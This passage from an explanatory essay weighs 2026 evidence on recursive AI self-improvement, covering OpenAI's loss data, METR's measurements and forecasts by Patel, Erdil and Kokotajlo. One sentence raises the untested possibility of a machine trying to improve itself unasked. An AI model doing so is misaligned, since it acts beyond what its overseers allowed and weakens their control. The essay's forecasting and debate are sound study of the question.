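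A sevenfold acceleration in loss, even if real, would not be a sevenfold acceleration in ability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Two such indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. The break in loss could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to measure on, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this accounts for the shape.

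Among the disputed premises, the 2026 evidence adds the most support to the claim that machines can help design their successors. Cegłowski's picture of a network with nowhere to tweak looks dated now that agents help write the code that trains the next network. The evidence bears less on *k*. METR measured one doubling of pace, over about a year, at a company where people still worked alongside the agents. Thorstad's claim concerns many rounds of improvement, and nobody has yet observed a loop that runs without people. A year of faster software work is also too short to show what happens when progress has to wait for new factories. None of it tests whether a machine would try to improve itself unasked.

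### Patel and Erdil

Close observers of the same events still disagree about how far the loop will go. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

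Patel reached this view by watching AI advance in domains where answers are easy to verify, and asking what that implied for AI research. The inference is reasonable for the many research questions that a small experiment can settle. It is shakier for ideas that can only be tested in a full-sized training run, because a computer can check a proof far sooner than anyone can check a three-month run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his long-held view that current systems lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and he calls it naive to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

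Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

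Erdil's 2040 and Patel's 2030 are forecasts of different events. A machine could outdo every expert in a field years before machines were doing all the work, much of which is physical. Erdil still gives the explosion itself a one in five chance, and both debaters thought the prospect serious enough that civilisation needs a plan for it. They disagree much more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
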